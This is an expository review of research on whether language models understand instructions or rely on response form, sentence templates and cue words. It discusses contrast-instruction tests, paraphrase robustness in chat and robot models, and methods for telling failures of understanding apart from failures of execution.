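Some responses begin by restating the request, which could have revealed the missing information. When Hewitt and colleagues removed these restatements and retrained OLMo, its win rate barely changed.

Training on a single narrow task also helped, except when the task was chess. A model trained only on poems still wrote an ordinary answer to a question about the names of US states. Even a hand-written program that adjusted Llama-2's word probabilities with three rules, without any training, won 24.4% of the time. The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, changed the probabilities of 15 words, and discouraged repetition.

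### Shallow learning or an ability from pretraining

Both sets of experiments suggest that instruction tuning teaches less about instructions than its name implies. This may be because tuned models barely use instructions and rely on the form of the answer, or because they do use instructions but learned to do so mostly in pretraining. Kung and Peng acknowledged that they had not studied what models might already understand about instructions before tuning.

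The response-only results favour pretraining. A model that answers a question about US state names with an explanation of those names must have used the question, and response-only training never showed it a question. Hewitt and colleagues also tested the pretrained models directly. For a request and its real response, they checked whether

P(response | request) > P(other response | request)

where the other response was a good answer to a different, randomly chosen request. This held 80.4% of the time for Llama-2 before any tuning and 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The pretrained models could apparently match responses to requests already, but they gave even higher probability to text that wasn't an answer at all.

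Research on what changes during tuning has had similar results. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which most of the changes affected stylistic words, such as transitions, while the factual content came from the untuned model. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a few changed words can still matter a lot. Similarly, a weak chess program might make the same move as a strong one 95% of the time and be weaker because of the other 5%.

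However, an ability learned in pretraining may not involve understanding meaning. Pretraining text contains many questions followed by answers, so a model could have learned its templates there. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo partly because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, but the pretraining text could still include ordinary web pages of questions and answers.

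The matching test is also easier than it looks. A random other response is usually about another subject, so a model could prefer a tiramisu recipe for a tiramisu request just because both mention tiramisu. It would pass without registering whether the request set a limit of 50 words. A harder version would use two contrast instructions, *i* and *i*′, on the same subject, with a correct response to each, *r* and *r*′. The model passes if

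log [P(*r* | *i*) / P(*r*′ | *i*)] − log [P(*r* | *i*′) / P(*r*′ | *i*′)] > 0

The difference is positive if changing the instruction shifts probability towards the right response. The subtraction is necessary because longer texts nearly always have lower probability, so a model might assign more probability to a 40-word summary than to a 70-word one under either instruction.

There is some evidence that response-only training falls short on detailed requirements. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with four newer pretrained models and three datasets. People judged 90% of the answers from the response-only versions of Gemma-2-9B acceptable. But on InFoBench, a benchmark that splits each request into separate requirements, the response-only version of Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 69%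 of them, against 77% for the ordinarily tuned version. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 74% and 79%.

In one example, the request was for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets. The response-only model put the keywords first and separated them with commas instead of semicolons. It followed the general request but missed the details. An and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most of the ability, and that paired examples make a model more sensitive to particular requirements. This seems the most reasonable interpretation for models of this size. It also means that a general judgement of answer quality is a poor test of whether a model follows the exact wording of a request.

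To measure how much tuning contributed, a tester with access to a pretrained model can train one copy on instruction-response pairs and another on the responses alone, then give both the same contrast instructions. If both change their answers correctly, the ability probably came from pretraining. If only the copy trained on pairs does so, it learned something from the instructions that it could not have learned from the responses alone.

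### Contrary instructions on questions the model can answer

A model may fail a contrast instruction because it can't do the second task. Deriving the second task from the first can reduce this problem, because a model that knows the answer to the first then needs only one more simple step.

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks*, took existing multiple-choice questions and asked for a modified answer, such as the correct answer in capitals, spelled backwards or increased by one. Two computer scientists tried 75 of the items and got 98.7% and 94.7% right. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.52 out of 1. Just asking for the text of the correct option instead of its letter lowered the models' scores by about 20% on average. All these models are now out of date, and spelling a word backwards is hard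 for a language model for reasons largely unrelated to understanding the request.

Murthy and colleagues also included instructions that should have had no effect. "Increase the answer by one if it is a number" changes nothing when the answer is a word, yet scores fell by 5% to 20% on such items. A contrast test should include items like these, because a model could otherwise pass by giving an unusual answer whenever it sees an unusual instruction.

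In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) used simpler changes and compared five sizes of a recent model, Qwen3.5. They paired each input with a standard instruction and a contrary one. The contrary instruction was to choose an incorrect option for multiple-choice questions, give the opposite label for texts with a positive or negative tone, and return twice the answer for arithmetic problems. They wrote three versions of each instruction with different wording.

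Their main measure is the share of items solved normally on which the model still gives the usual answer. If *y* is the usual correct answer, *ŷ*ₛ the model's answer to the standard instruction and *ŷ*ₙ its answer to the contrary one, then

failure rate = P(*ŷ*ₙ = *y* | *ŷ*ₛ = *y*)

The measure includes only items that the model can solve, because a model that doesn't know the correct option will often choose a wrong one by accident, which would look like following the instruction. The table gives averages over the three wordings for multiple-choice questions from RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) and ARC-Challenge (school science), film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and arithmetic problems from MultiArith.

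| Parameters | RACE-Middle, solved normally (%) | RACE-Middle, failure rate (%) | ARC-Challenge, failure rate (%) | Rotten Tomatoes, failure rate (%) | MultiArith, solved normally (%) | MultiArith, failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 81.1 | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 90.6 | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 19.9 |
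| 9 billion | 92.8 | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 97.0 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, the smallest model answered 70% of the questions correctly. When told to choose an incorrect answer instead, it still gave the same correct answer nearly every time. It would have looked stable on a test made only of paraphrases. The largest model almost always changed its answer. In this model family, and with these instructions, mainly the small models ignored the request.

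The intermediate results are harder to interpret. Random guessing among four options would give a failure rate of 25%, which is what the 9-billion-parameter model scored on RACE-Middle. With two labels, guessing would give 50%, close to that model's rate on Rotten Tomatoes. We can't tell from these averages alone whether the model followed the instruction on most items or lost track of the task.

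Results for the individual wordings help explain the averages. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings. A spread that large is possible only if the model failed less than 10% of the time with one wording and more than 80% with another. The model was therefore not guessing, since it could carry out the reversal when the request was worded one way but mostly ignored the request when it was worded another way.

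Rewording the standard instruction on the same sentences had almost no effect, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A tester who paraphrased only the standard instruction would have concluded that the model handled rewording well. The contrast instructions also need to be paraphrased, and these paraphrases are probably more informative, because the model's usual answer would be wrong.

MultiArith is an exception to the improvement with size. The failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion, although the larger model solved nearly every problem under the standard instruction. In an average run, the 27-billion model gave the plain answer to about 31 of the roughly 175 problems it could solve. The rate varied by 8.8 points across wordings, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

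Part of the increase may come from how failure is measured. For arithmetic, the failure rate counts only answers that match the original, undoubled answer, so a model that tries to double 12 and returns 26 counts as having followed the instruction. If the smaller model made more such mistakes, its failure rate would be too low. Counting correctly doubled answers, unchanged answers and other errors separately would show whether this happened. The rates for the two smallest models on MultiArith mean very little, because those models solved only about 16 and 11 of the 180 problems.

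Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' reasoning mode, and for the multiple-choice and tone tasks they read only the probabilities of the permitted answers at the first token. This avoids errors in extracting answers, but it measures the model's immediate response, which a model that usually reasons before answering might correct. The study also covers only one model family and one type of contrary instruction per task, so the model sizes at which the failures disappear may differ for other models and instructions.

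### Instructions that oppose a model's habits

*Inverse IFEval* gives some evidence on reasoning. It has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. In one type of prompt, the model must deliberately give wrong answers. A typical prompt of this type contains ten easy questions, and the model must answer all of them but get only five right. The table shows how often several models from 2025 succeeded, as judged by a language model.

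| Model | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0 | 26.2 |

The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did far better than the non-reasoning version. *Inverse IFEval* attributes such differences to reflection, which lets a model override habits from training. Reasoning could also help simply by letting the model plan which five questions to get wrong. A model that understood the request but miscounted would fail, just like one that ignored the request.

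The Chinese and English prompts are translations of each other, so they are a kind of paraphrase. But the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 36 points higher in Chinese. The model could carry out the request, so its English failures can't all come from a lack of ability. Either the English wording was less effective or the judge was stricter in English.

The benchmark's overall score is harder to interpret because some of its eight types don't reverse an instruction. In "question correction", the prompt is a multiple-choice question with no correct option, and the model is supposed to point this out without being asked. A model that picks the nearest option may be following the instruction as written. Reasoning lowered Qwen3 235B's English score on this type from 34.8% to 5.9%. *Inverse IFEval* also doesn't pair each input with a matching standard instruction, so a tester can't restrict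 the score to tasks the model would normally solve.

Another difficulty is that models format their answers differently by default. A ban on bullet points requires a change from a model that would have used them, but not from one that would have written paragraphs anyway. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore first collects each model's answer to the same question without any formatting instructions, then separates the requirements that conflict with this default answer from those that agree with it.

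Gao and colleagues' benchmark has 5,000 instructions with three formatting requirements each. A model gets credit for an opposed requirement only if it satisfies that requirement in every version of the question that contains it. The main score averages the success rates for one, two and three opposed requirements at a time. Ten recent models scored between 34.0% and 64.7%. On single opposed requirements, the best model, Kimi K3, succeeded 80.2% of the time. The researchers discarded the easier instructions, so these figures understate how often the models would succeed on ordinary requests.

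Counting only the requirements that opposed a model's default answers also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied all three requirements slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B (66.4% to 65.5%), but Qwen scored higher on the requirements that opposed its defaults (47.8% to 44.8%). The two models faced different sets of opposed requirements, so this doesn't prove that Qwen is better at overriding its defaults. The results do show that ordinary compliance scores include many requirements that a model would have met without being asked.

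The same check works for any requirement with a verifier. Before using "at most 50 words", the tester can request the summary with no limit and count the words. If the model writes 43 words by default, it already meets the limit, and the tester should use a lower limit or choose a longer article.

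## Checking for sentence patterns and cue words that stand in for meaning

A model that changes its answer when the instruction changes must be using something in the instruction, but not necessarily its meaning. It could be relying on the sentence's grammar, or on a single word that usually appeared with one kind of task in training.

Researchers call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where was Mozart born?" have the same template, since each consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb.

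A pattern can become a cue for a subject area when it is much more common there than in the training data as a whole. For a pattern τ and an area *d*, this means that P(τ | *d*) is much larger than P(τ). Suppose that 5% of the training prompts are about geography, that 40% of those have the pattern above, and that no other prompts have it. The pattern then makes up 2% of the data, and

P(geography | τ) = P(τ | geography) × P(geography) / P(τ) = 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.02 = 1

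A model that recognises the pattern can identify the subject without using the other words. Doing so never causes a mistake in training, so training does not correct it.

### One pattern for each subject area

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models learn such cues. It illustrates the problem with an example in which a trained model answers "France" to four variants of the Paris question. "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" uses synonyms and keeps both the pattern and the meaning. "Where is Paris undefined?" uses an antonym, and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is nonsense, but both keep the pattern. "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" is a paraphrase with a different pattern.

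For the main experiment, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and each relation had its own sentence pattern. The models had to supply the last word or name. The researchers kept the wording vague, using "association" where a normal sentence would have "is located in", so that no single word would reveal the topic.

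They then swapped the patterns, so that a fact about a country, for example, appeared in the pattern used only for genres during training. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy, with the country sentences as examples.

| Version | Example, with the country as the answer | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
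| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

On the original wording, the swap lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.42 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 0.92 to 0.51. Accuracy fell about as much in the models without instruction tuning.

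### Pattern matching or sensible repair

Someone who received "Where is Paris undefined?" in a text message would probably assume a typo and answer "France". A model that gives the same answer may also be making a sensible correction, and neither the antonym version nor the nonsense version can rule this out.

The swap between areas can test whether a model is only guessing what people meant. It keeps the same pair, Paris and France, and puts Paris in a well-formed sentence with the same vague meaning, so there is nothing to repair. A model that was only good at guessing what people meant should do at least as well on this sentence as on a damaged one. But the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 on the swapped sentences and 0.93 on the antonym versions in the familiar pattern. It scored 0.13 on nonsense, so the pattern alone was rarely enough, and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical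 of how these models behaved.

The results don't show that the cue was purely grammatical. The synonym and antonym versions keep many of the original's small words, such as "is", "to" and "a", while the nonsense version drops most of them. None of the paraphrases follow the training patterns, yet the model scored 0.84 with its own area's paraphrase and 0.50 with another area's. Most of that difference probably comes from familiar words such as "fundamental association".

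A more serious limitation is that "association" doesn't specify a relation. Paris is associated with France, with Europe and with being a city. Because the wording was deliberately vague, the sentence pattern was the main clue to which relation was meant, and a model that relied on it was using the best information available. Some published errors fit this explanation. When Catalonia appeared in the pattern used for asking what kind of thing something is, a model answered "province" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was Spain.

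The experiment shows that models readily learn to treat a sentence pattern as a code for a type of question. It doesn't show that the pattern would override words that state the question clearly. To test that, a tester would need sentences that state the relation, such as "The country that contains Paris is", and would swap their patterns while keeping the relation the same.

### Results on released models

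Shaib and colleagues also tested models that other developers had already trained, using instructions from the FLAN collection. They couldn't control which patterns went with which subjects, so they grouped templates by the model's answers. A template counted as "in-domain" for an item if the model answered that item correctly with it, and "cross-domain" if the model failed. The table shows accuracy after they replaced words with synonyms, for labelling the tone of tweets (Sentiment140) and for deciding whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI).

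| Model | Tweets, in-domain | Tweets, cross-domain | Inference, in-domain | Inference, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

These gaps are much weaker evidence than the swap. The in-domain group contains only successes, so we would expect a model to do better on slight rewordings of those prompts than on rewordings of prompts it had failed. A template that was unclear for an ordinary reason would produce the same gap, even without a link between grammar and subject. The samples also look very small, since Llama 4 Maverick's four in-domain scores on tweets are all multiples of one sixth and GPT-4o-mini's are multiples of one eighth.

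Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model was trained on FLAN. They didn't test any reasoning models.

### Task words in FLAN instructions

A single word can also become a cue. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added the phrase "without generating unrelated text" to FLAN instructions. They also replaced "text" with one of eight nouns characteristic of particular tasks in FLAN's templates, such as "questions", "summaries" and "hypotheses". None of these additions should change which outputs are correct, because a correct answer to an exam question, for example, contains no unrelated summaries anyway.

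The tests covered three FLAN-tuned models on the MMLU exam questions and on BBH, a set of 23 harder tasks. The column for "text" averages over ten synonyms of "unrelated".

| Model and benchmark | Standard instruction (%) | With "text" (%) | With a task word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B, MMLU | 47.1 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| Flan-T5 11B, MMLU | 52.5 | 49.1 | 45.8 |
| Flan-UL2 20B, MMLU | 53.1 | 48.8 | 33.3 |
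| Flan-T5 3B, BBH | 33.7 | 30.3 | 26.3 |
| Flan-T5 11B, BBH | 41.0 | 33.1 | 31.2 |
| Flan-UL2 20B, BBH | 34.5 | 20.9 | 14.7 |

Part of the loss comes from adding any phrase at all. For Flan-T5 11B on BBH, the phrase with "text" lowered the score by 8 points, and the task words lowered it by only about 2 more. The task words mattered most for Flan-UL2 on MMLU, where they lowered the score by 15.5 points more than "text" did. The drop also varied widely by word, with "answers" lowering that model's score by 1.2 points and "questions" by 35.1.

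Flan-UL2 drops to about 18% for "questions", below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must often have written something other than a permitted option, perhaps a question of its own. Suzuki and colleagues counted only exact matches with the correct answer, so a correct answer with extra text would also have failed.

The added phrase contains a negation, so a second explanation is that the models may have missed "without" and read the phrase as a request to generate questions. That would also be a failure to understand, but a different one from treating the noun as a cue. The version with "text" can't separate the two, since a model that missed "without" there would still write text. A positive phrase, such as "keeping in mind that other questions may follow", would test the noun without the negation. All three models are old, and large recent models may not share the weakness.

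### Cues in the training data of chat models

Tülu 3, an open chat model with published training data, provides stronger evidence that patterns can override clear wording. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for inappropriate responses and traced them to that data. About 250 of the training prompts are questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is to reject the premise. Tülu 3 learned to do this even when the premise was true. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not.

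Murray and colleagues also established that the training data caused the models to reject true facts. They trained more models, and those given fewer examples of false inventions or more examples of true ones rejected fewer true facts. All of these models still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so a test made up only of false inventions would have missed the problem. The test has to include both true and false cases with the same sentence pattern.

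Tülu 3 also sometimes answered ordinary questions with computer code when they were worded formally. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of programming exercises. A tester can search for such words by counting how often each word appears in each part of the training data. To test a suspected word, the tester can give the model both "Elucidate the water cycle in at most 50 words" and "Explain the water cycle in at most 50 words" and count how often each prompt produces code.

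A rewrite can also lower scores by making a task harder, so it helps to include a model that was not trained on the cue. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with phrases such as "You will be shown". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Results for the comparison model, Qwen2-7B, changed little, which suggests that the rewritten questions were not much harder.

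Murray and colleagues used an automated search to test closed models. One language model wrote prompts that combined randomly chosen features, another scored the responses for a particular kind of failure, and the search concentrated on the features that produced the worst scores. It found failures in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When given some advice about what to do in different weather, GPT-5.1 responded with a program, apparently because the advice repeated the word "if".

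Murray and colleagues searched for prompts that cause failures, so their results can't measure how common failures are. But the failures often persisted after rewording. They wrote 20 rewordings of each prompt they found and sampled 100 responses to each, and the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent in most experiments. A paraphrase test might therefore give a stable result because every version contains the same cue. Without the training data, the causes of these failures remain a guess.

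### Robot policies trained on a few sentences

In recent tests, rewording instructions has reduced performance most in models that control robots. These vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually build them by fine-tuning a model that already handles language well. OpenVLA, for example, is based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, developers fine-tune each version of a model on ten tasks with one fixed sentence per task, then test it on the same ten sentences.

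High scores on standard tasks are weak evidence that a system can follow reworded instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six released systems whose success rates on the standard tasks were within 1.6 points of one another. Their success rates on reworded instructions differed by up to 31 points.

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,092 rewordings of the instructions for ten tasks that all start from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. The rewordings lowered the success rates of seven models by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. Plain synonyms for objects, such as "range" for "stove", lowered success the most, even more than hints such as "The stove is still off", which a person might not take as a command. One model succeeded 90.0% of the time when the object kept its name and 41.7% when it did not. Training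 on four times as many tasks, each with only its original instruction, hardly changed the drop in success.

Training on more wordings did. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA further on the same demonstrations with 210 phrasings. They gave a control copy the same amount of further training with the original ten sentences.

| Version of OpenVLA | Original sentence (%) | Rewording (%) | Rewording withheld from training (%) | Another task's sentence (%) |
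|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Further training, original sentences | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | not reported |
| Further training, varied phrasings | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |

The control copy shows that the improvement came from the phrasings, not the additional training. The last column shows that the robot didn't become robust by ignoring language, since it almost always failed when given the sentence for a different task. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the rewordings had changed the task, but the estimated losses were similar without those items.

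The same check shows that the apparent robustness of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, is misleading. Rewording barely lowered its success rate on these tasks, but the model also succeeded 74% of the time when given the wrong instruction, because the scene usually made the task clear. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, rewording lowered its success rate by 10.4 points. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly found models whose actions stayed the same when the instruction was meaningless.

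The language model inside a robot model often retains the meaning of a reworded request. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran a robot model on a reworded instruction but, just before the last stage of action generation, replaced the language model's output with its output for the original sentence. Success rose from 60% to 96%. Even without this replacement, the movements produced by a rewording were closer to those for the correct task than to those for any of nine other tasks in 67.5% of cases. The stage that produces the movements had apparently adapted to the internal signals that one particular sentence produces.

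Chat models could have the same weakness, because a model that represents a reworded request correctly may still have learned a behaviour that depends on the original wording. But the robots' losses are a poor estimate of how much chat models would lose. General chat models train on many phrasings, and rewording lowers the scores of most recent ones by only a few points on average. Robot data is also unusually lopsided. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that hundreds of images and movements may share a single instruction, so a model can learn a great deal without attending closely to language.

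Language models tuned on one fixed prompt sometimes work on others too. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models with a single template to produce random values from a stated distribution, and found that their improvement carried over to reworded prompts. But the rewordings were mild. Some only added words around the original prompt, and another moved the numbers into a data format. Li and colleagues found that replacing words lowered OpenVLA's score by 14.8 points, while restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0. Tests of a chat model fine-tuned on one prompt should therefore also include restructured requests, and compare the model with a copy trained on the same examples with varied wording.

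## Telling failure to understand from failure to carry out

Yin and Zhang's robot model usually represented reworded requests correctly but still made the wrong movements. *RoboFollow* (2026) found both kinds of failure in robot models. The part that handles images and language often misread the scene, and even when it read the scene correctly, the movements often didn't match. Chat models can fail in the same two ways. If a model has to describe the water cycle in exactly 200 characters and writes 187, it may have ignored the number or miscounted.

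Miscounting is quite likely, because language models read and write text in tokens rather than characters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 36 kinds of requirement, including an exact character count. Grok 4.1 met the character count 0.0% of the time, even when it was the only requirement in the prompt. That is hardly evidence that Grok doesn't know what "exactly" means. A tester who treats every such failure as template matching will underestimate what models understand.

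### Four checks on one requirement

Suppose a tester asked for "exactly 200 characters, including spaces and punctuation", and the model wrote 187. The tester can run four checks, each in a new conversation.

**Restating.** The tester asks the model to explain the requirement and then asks questions that the request doesn't answer word for word, such as whether 203 characters would be acceptable.

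The tester shows the model finished descriptions of 40, 200 or 900 characters, one at a time, and asks whether each complies with the instruction. A rough estimate is enough to reject the descriptions of 40 and 900 characters, but rejecting one of 195 would take the same counting as the original task.

**Choosing.** The tester shows the model two descriptions, states their lengths, and asks which one follows the instruction. One has 200 characters, including 162 letters, and the other has 247 characters, including 200 letters. The model doesn't have to count anything, so a wrong choice suggests that it missed the part about spaces and punctuation.

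The tester lets the model run short programs and revise its text. The model still has to decide what to count and what total to aim for. A tool that reported "13 characters too short" would give away part of what the instruction means.

| Restating | Judging | Choosing | With the tool | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Complies | It understands the requirement but miscounted, or lost sight of the length while writing |
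| Right | Right | Right | Fails | It understands the requirement but can't revise a text to an exact length, or uses the tool badly |
| Says that spaces don't count | Right | Picks 200 letters | Counts only letters | It misunderstood part of the requirement |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Fails | It can repeat the requirement but not apply it |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Complies | It understands the requirement but explains it badly |

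Each check needs several questions, because a model that guesses between two texts is right half the time but would make ten correct choices in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The tester should also change the number. If the request becomes "exactly 247 characters", the other text is correct, and a model that prefers shorter texts will fail. The same change helps with the tool, because a model may have learned a standard program for checking length without connecting it to the request.

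### Correct restatements of broken rules

Restating an instruction is the easiest check to pass without understanding, since the model can copy the requirement from the prompt. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed limits, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or add components. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate query to ask the model to restate the brief. The last restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, but many proposals no longer kept to the limits. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured runs with both a correct restatement and a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

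Kruthof calls this "knows-but-violates", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The brief was still in the conversation, so, as Kruthof acknowledges, the restatements show only that the models could reproduce the limits on demand. In 91.1% of these cases, the judge's score also meant that the proposal had stretched a limit, not clearly broken it. A violation need not come from misunderstanding or inability either, because the user kept asking for more, and a model could understand a limit but still give priority to the latest request.

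A restatement can fail for a practical reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements were only 81.2% accurate at first, because a cap on output length affected 166 of the 228. When Kruthof raised the cap, every run under pressure passed the restatement check.

Asking for the restatement in a separate conversation also keeps it from breaking the rule in the output being tested. Vasileva sorted 5,267 failures in which a model used a forbidden letter. In 210 of them, the model had used the letter while stating the rule, as in "no letter 'k'". In another 989, it had used the letter while explaining why it couldn't do the task. Such refusals made up 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures. GPT-5.2 may have been wrong that it couldn't do the task, but it had evidently registered the rule.

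### When judging is as hard as doing

Moon, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Find the Intention of Instruction*, reversed the judging task by showing models a text and asking which of four instructions had produced it. When the three wrong instructions were random, GPT-4o picked the right one in 99.5% of the cases where it picked any. When the wrong instructions differed from the right one only in a detail, it was right 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Moon and colleagues concluded that models struggled to understand how an instruction relates to its response.

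However, many of the details required counting. In the published example, the text has 70 words and three sentences, and the wrong instructions include "longer than 100 words" and "less than 3 sentences". A model could understand these instructions and still pick one because it miscounted. The example also lists a limit on words in capitals as wrong, although the text meets it. If that isn't a misprint, some questions had two correct answers.

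The question format itself caused failures. Mistral 7B picked one of the four instructions in only 31.1% of the cases with detailed differences. In the rest, it did something else, such as carrying out one of the instructions. All the models are now out of date, but the design problem remains, because judging an output can separate understanding from execution only when it takes less skill than producing the output.

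Carrying out the instruction clearly took less skill in an experiment from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026). The system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and after some unrelated conversation the user asked for a reply in French. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7% after one unrelated exchange to zero after eight. When asked directly, the model still detected both the conflict and the non-compliant replies almost perfectly, so the failures can't have come from not knowing what "only in English" meant. But the direct question pointed the model to the rule, so its success doesn't show that it was considering the rule while it wrote its replies.

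For models that write out their reasoning, Kariyappa and Suh used that text to find where each failure began. A model could miss an instruction, give priority to the wrong one, or plan correctly and then write something else. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret code, then included the code in the reply. They treat the written reasoning as evidence of how the model reached its answer, not as a perfect record.

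Another approach is to score different parts of the same reply separately. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight small open models sort news articles into four categories and reply in a strict JSON format. With the original prompt, 94.7% of Llama 3 8B's replies contained valid JSON, but with one paraphrase only 14.8% did. The chosen categories mostly stayed the same, so Maiti and Chowdhury attribute the loss to execution, not understanding.

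The stable categories show that the model still understood the sorting task, though a news article and a list of four categories make that task fairly obvious. They don't show that it understood the reworded format instructions, which may be the part it missed. The model was able to write JSON, because it did so with the original prompt. Some replies may also have been cut off by the 150-token limit.

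### Potemkin understanding

When models define a concept correctly and then misapply it, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were all façade. Their argument depends on how people misunderstand things. Let an interpretation *f* label every possible example or definition of a concept as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for any interpretation a person might hold,

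*f* = *f*\* on *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in *S* correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The main experiment used a single definition question as the keystone.

The best-known example fits a failure to carry out the instruction at least as well as a failure to understand it. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. It could restate the rule and judge the result, and failed only at producing the word. The models' errors in classifying ready-made examples are harder to explain this way, because the models didn't have to produce the examples. But some of those examples were Reddit comments that experts had labelled for psychological biases, and those labels are probably disputable.

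Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then to classify it in a separate query. A model with a mistaken but consistent idea of the concept should agree with itself. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time and o3-mini 1.5%. The researchers interpret disagreement as evidence of conflicting ideas of the same concept, but a slip in writing the example would also produce it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, disagreed with itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 (2% against 6.5%), as one would expect if reasoning catches slips. Yet R1 failed more of the editing tasks (52% against 36%), so slips that reasoning can catch do not explain all the failures.

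The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people, too, can memorise a definition without being able to apply it. The objection is strong because the whole argument rests on a claim about people, and the study didn't measure a human error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concept wouldn't make these errors, but they support this only with examples. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and the models did only modestly better on further questions.

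The post also objects that doubling the error rates, so that guessing counts as 100% error, makes the results look worse. This is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the paper never doubled. The 40% failure rate on those tasks should therefore not be halved. The post itself accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

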